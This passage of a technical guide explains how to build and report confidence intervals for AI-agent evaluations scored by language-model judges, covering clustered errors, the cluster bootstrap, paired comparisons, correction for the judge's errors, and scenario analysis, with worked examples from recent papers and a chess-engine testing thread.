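| Correct belief, 10% random errors | k of about 11 | 0.02 |

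The less consistent agent has one tenth of the other's loss. Experiments or trusted labels would reveal the first agent's mistake, but a consistency score does not, because it measures the agent's decisions against a standard that includes its false belief.

Helzner recognises that an agent with distorted beliefs can still have a high k. His model is also very flexible, because it describes each of 30 claims or gambles with 32 features and can therefore fit almost any pattern of beliefs about them. An agent that always chose the claim with the lowest reference number could therefore look highly consistent. The model's starting assumptions about beliefs limit this flexibility, but they can't establish that the beliefs are reasonable. A low k is also ambiguous, because the agent may be choosing at random or following a different standard. Helzner therefore uses k only to compare agents or settings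 within the same design, not to rank how rational they are in general.

Inconsistency is easier to interpret. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, at least one of those choices must be wrong unless all three options are equally good. This holds whatever the agent believes or wants, as long as the options' real values stay the same. Counting cycles that have no choices in common gives a minimum number of mistakes, as did showing language-model judges the answers in both orders.

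## Combining the errors into one interval and reporting it

An evaluator who has trusted labels can measure most of the errors in a score. But each formula so far covers only some of these errors, and most assume the decisions are independent. The final interval has to cover all the measurable errors together. Some errors can't be detected from the data, and the evaluator has to show their possible effect separately.

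### Decisions that come in clusters

Forty moves from one game carry less information than forty moves from forty games, because a player who misjudges the opening may make several related mistakes. Suppose each game contributes m decisions, and the scores of any two decisions from the same game have a correlation of ρ. Each decision then shares part of its error with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by

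design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 40 decisions a game and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. An evaluation of 4,000 decisions from 100 games therefore carries as much information as about 4,000/2.95, or 1,360, independent decisions, and its interval should be 1.7 times as wide as the one from the usual formula. Doubling the number of games would double the information, but longer games would not help much, because 100 games of any length can never carry more information than 100/0.05 = 2,000 independent decisions.

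Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula that doesn't require the correlation to be the same in every cluster. For each cluster, the evaluator adds up the differences between its scores and the overall average, then combines these totals:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of total²)

where n is the number of decisions. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, this gave a standard error 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 1.10. A statistical model with a single correlation for all clusters is an alternative, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a model is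 only approximate when some passages have very similar questions and others don't.

Data can also have clusters at more than one level. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to prompt wording, at first treated its items as independent when calculating intervals. But its 250 relevance items came from 50 search topics, and its 250 coherence items came from 92 documents. Recalculating the intervals with clustering by topic and document changed none of the conclusions. For two of the four tasks, however, intervals labelled as clustered by source were clustered only by item.

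### The cluster bootstrap

When a score involves several steps, simulation is easier than working out a formula. The cluster bootstrap imitates repeating the evaluation with new games:

1. Draw 100 games at random from the 100 in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the decisions of each game that was drawn.
3. Calculate the complete score, including any correction.
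4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

Resampling single decisions instead of whole games would ignore the correlation and make the interval too narrow again. The same applies to an evaluation that includes several wordings of each question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions and keeps each question's paraphrases together.

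The method needs a reasonable number of clusters. Zhu's test of a checklist judge had only 13 questions with usable verdicts. With 13 clusters, a bootstrap interval for a simple average is about 14% too narrow, even if the clusters are the same size and their averages are normally distributed.

### Comparing two agents on the same decisions

Two agents should face the same decisions, because a hard decision then tends to lower both scores and partly cancels from the difference. If r is the correlation between the agents' scores on the same decision, then

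standard error of the difference = √(a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b)

where a and b are the two agents' standard errors. If both are 1 point and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, compared with 1.41 points for agents scored on separate decisions. The variance is half as large, so pairing does the work of twice as many decisions. (In a worked example with the same correlation, Miller gives the reduction as a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

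With clustered data, the evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each decision and applies the clustered formula to the differences. In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws one sample of games per round and scores both agents on it.

Repeated runs can make a comparison more precise, but they aren't new decisions, so the evaluator should average the runs on each decision before calculating the standard error. Counting them separately would make the interval too narrow. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller, especially when the noise between runs is larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

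### Carrying the judge's errors into the interval

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to combine clustering with a judge's errors. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Criticisms of the same paper are related, and usually one scientist rated them all, so the researchers treated the paper as the unit of analysis.

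Averaged by paper, 48.2% of the criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers were correct, significant and well supported (95% interval 42.2% to 54.3%). Treating all 1,139 criticisms as independent gives almost the same figure, 47.8%, but the interval is about half as wide (44.9% to 50.7%). Two agents can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% by paper (52.3% to 67.4%), which overlaps with the human reviewers' interval, but the paired difference is 11.6 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 20.3.

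The researchers also wanted to know how often two reviewers of a paper make the same criticism. This meant comparing more than 65,000 pairs of criticisms, so they used GPT-5.4 as the judge. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. They calculated the intervals as follows:

1. They drew 82 papers with replacement and calculated the share of pairs that GPT-5.4 had called similar.
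2. They redrew the sensitivity by simulating 70 verdicts that were each right with a probability of 87.1%, and the specificity by simulating 94 verdicts with a probability of 96.8%.
3. They applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with these three figures.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results.

| Reviewers compared | Pairs of criticisms | Judged similar | Corrected share | 95% interval |
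|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI reviewers | 4,329 | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 23,642 | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two human reviewers | 19,901 | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |

The interval for two human reviewers is wide despite the 19,901 pairs because it depends heavily on GPT-5.4's three mistakes on the 94 dissimilar pairs. With one mistake instead of three, the corrected share would have been 5.7%, and with five it would have been 0.8%. Labelling more dissimilar pairs would narrow this interval, whereas judging more pairs would hardly help.

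The corrected difference between AI and human reviewers, about 17.5 points, is more certain than you would expect from the uncertainty in each figure. If the judge's error rates are the same for both kinds of pair, an error in the specificity shifts both corrected shares in the same direction, so it mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their correction assumes the same error rates for all pairs. None of the 164 labelled pairs compared criticisms from two human reviewers, so they call the assumption that the rates carry over to such pairs "plausible but untested". If the true specificity on those pairs were 95%, the corrected share would be 1.2% instead of 3.4%.

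Their interval also leaves out some of the calibration error, because the simulation redraws the 164 pairs as if they were independent, though they came from only 32 papers. In Zhu's results, treating the verdicts as independent gives an interval of about ±2 points for the share of missing claims that the judge accepted, whereas resampling whole questions gives ±5. An evaluator can avoid this problem by resampling the labelled papers whole, in the same way as the scored ones.

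### Errors that need scenarios

An error belongs in the interval if repeating part of the evaluation would show how large it is. The evaluator can measure sampling error by scoring other games, calibration error by having the panel label other decisions, and random noise in the reference by running it again. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured this random noise by having GPT-4o mini judge 200 cases per task ten times. The resulting intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the same as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

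The data could look the same whether shared errors, a biased panel or a future change in the mix of cases has a large effect on the score or none. The evaluator can only recalculate the score under stated assumptions and report the range of results. Including these effects in the interval would require a probability for each set of assumptions, which the data don't provide.

The choice of judge can go in either group. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges assess 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while noise between repeated runs contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. In two applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been two to three times as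 wide. Scoring more answers makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows around one judge's opinion.

Messing recommends averaging over several judges, or else reporting how much the result depends on the judge. He projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. The choice of judge matters much less if the evaluator corrects the score with trusted labels, because the evaluator can use them to measure each judge's error.

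### From a raw score to a final statement

Suppose a coding agent works on 100 tasks and makes 40 decisions in each, such as which file to change. A language-model judge passes 3,320 of the 4,000 decisions, or 83%. The ordinary formula gives an interval of ±1.2 points. Decisions from the same task have a correlation of 0.05, which widens the interval to ±2.0 points.

The trusted labels come from a panel that judged 400 decisions by earlier agents, each from a different task, and called 300 good and 100 bad. The judge passed 270 of the good ones and rejected 80 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9, its specificity 0.8 and Youden's J 0.7. These rates and the pass rate are the same as in the earlier Rogan–Gladen example, so the corrected accuracy is again 90%. The correction divides errors in the pass rate by J, so the ±2.0 becomes ±2.9.

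| Source of error | Effect on the corrected accuracy | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the 100 tasks | ±2.9 points | Interval |
| Random noise in the judge's verdicts | ±0.7, already part of the ±2.9 | Interval |
| Sensitivity, from 300 good decisions | ±4.4 points | Interval |
| Specificity, from 100 bad decisions | ±1.1 points | Interval |
| Judge is more lenient with this agent | −8.5 points | Scenario |
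| Panel accepted a fifth of the bad decisions | −7.5 points | Scenario |
| Half of future tasks are hard | −4 points | Scenario |

The judge's noise is ±0.7 points if its verdict is a coin toss on a tenth of the decisions and the same every time on the rest. The 4,000 verdicts already include this noise, so adding it separately would count it twice. The other three measured errors are independent, so the evaluator combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, √(2.9² + 4.4² + 1.1²), which is about 5 points. The interval runs from 85% to 95%. A bootstrap that draws 100 tasks and redraws both of the judge's rates in every round should give nearly the same result.

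The first scenario allows for errors that the judge shares with this agent but not with earlier agents. If the judge recognises 95% of this agent's good decisions but only 70% of its bad ones, the corrected accuracy is (0.83 + 0.7 − 1)/0.65 = 81.5%.

In the second scenario, the panel was too lenient, and 25 of its 300 "good" labels belong to bad decisions. If the judge rejected 20 of those 25, about the same rate as for the other bad decisions, it passed 265 of the 275 decisions that were actually good. Its sensitivity is then 96.4% instead of 90%, and the corrected accuracy falls to 82.5%.

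The third scenario concerns future use. Suppose a quarter of the 100 tasks were hard, and the agent's corrected accuracy was 94% on easy tasks and 78% on hard ones. If half of future tasks are hard, its accuracy will be 86%.

The evaluator could then write:

> On coding tasks like these 100, an estimated 90% of the agent's decisions are correct (95% interval 85% to 95%, corrected for the judge's errors). This assumes that the judge errs as often on this agent as on earlier ones, and that the panel's labels are right. If the judge is more lenient with this agent, or the panel was too lenient, the figure could be about 82%. If half of the tasks are hard, it would be about 86%.

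Testing the first scenario would take trusted labels for some of this agent's own decisions.

Existing software covers only part of this calculation. The evalstats tool, presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), uses a random sample of human labels to correct averages, intervals and differences between agents. The correction requires at least 50 items and can't yet be combined with data from repeated runs.

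### What a report must state

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list 45 questions that evaluators should answer when they use a language model as a judge. The questions cover the judge and its purpose in detail, but none asks for a confidence interval by name. A report needs both kinds of information:

- the number of decisions and the number of games or tasks they came from, how the evaluator chose them, and what wider set of decisions they represent
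- the judge's version, settings and full prompt, and the date of access, or the members of the panel and its rule for disagreements
- how the evaluator computed the score, with any exclusions and both the raw and corrected values
- the source of the trusted labels, whether they include hard cases, and the counts behind the sensitivity and specificity
- how the evaluator calculated the interval and which errors it includes
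- separate results for each situation type, and a paired difference for each comparison between agents
- the errors the interval leaves out, with a scenario for each one that could change the conclusion

The date of access matters because companies can update or withdraw a model without notice. Chehbouni and colleagues also warn against assuming that a judge validated on one task will work on another. They ask evaluators to disclose which models and prompts they tried before choosing the final judge. If an evaluator picks the prompt that agrees best with the calibration set, agreement will tend to be higher on that set than on new decisions.

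A report of the interval should state the wider set of decisions because, as Fiedler notes, an interval applies beyond the benchmark only if the test questions are a representative sample of that set.

### Signs of an interval that is too narrow

Readers can check many intervals against the ordinary formula, which gives ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a pass rate p over n decisions. If the interval for a judge's score matches this exactly, it doesn't account for clustering or the judge's errors. A score with the Rogan–Gladen correction should have an interval at least 1/J times as wide as the raw score's, which is about 1.4 times when J is 0.7.

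Another warning sign is that the report doesn't give the number of clusters. An n larger than the number of distinct decisions is also a warning sign, because it suggests that the evaluator counted repeated runs as new data.

A perfect record on a small calibration set can also make an interval too narrow. If GPT-5.4 had been right on all 94 dissimilar pairs, every redraw would have given a specificity of 100%, so the simulation would have included no uncertainty about specificity. But a judge that wrongly accepts 3% of such pairs has about a 6% chance of making no mistake on 94 of them. Lee and colleagues' interval avoids this problem by adding one success and one failure to the counts.

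The clearest sign that an interval is too narrow is a repeated evaluation that gives a very different result. In the 2008 forum thread *more on engine testing*, the programmer of the chess engine Crafty, posting as bob, described two runs of 25,000 games with the same version. Crafty's rating was +2 in one run and −19 in the other, each with an interval of ±4. The interval for the difference should be about ±6, but the difference was 21.

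bob blamed small variations in timing that made every game unpredictable. H. G. Muller replied that the interval already allows for unpredictable games as long as they are independent, so something must have linked the games within a run. Another participant suggested that a program might have stayed in memory between games, so that a fault in one game affected later ones.

Muller also pointed out that all the games used the same 40 starting positions and five opponents. If Crafty's expected score varies by 5 percentage points between starting positions, using only 40 of them adds an error of about ±11 rating points, however many games it plays. Both intervals would then be far too narrow as estimates of Crafty's general strength, though this error can't explain the gap between the two runs, because they used the same positions.
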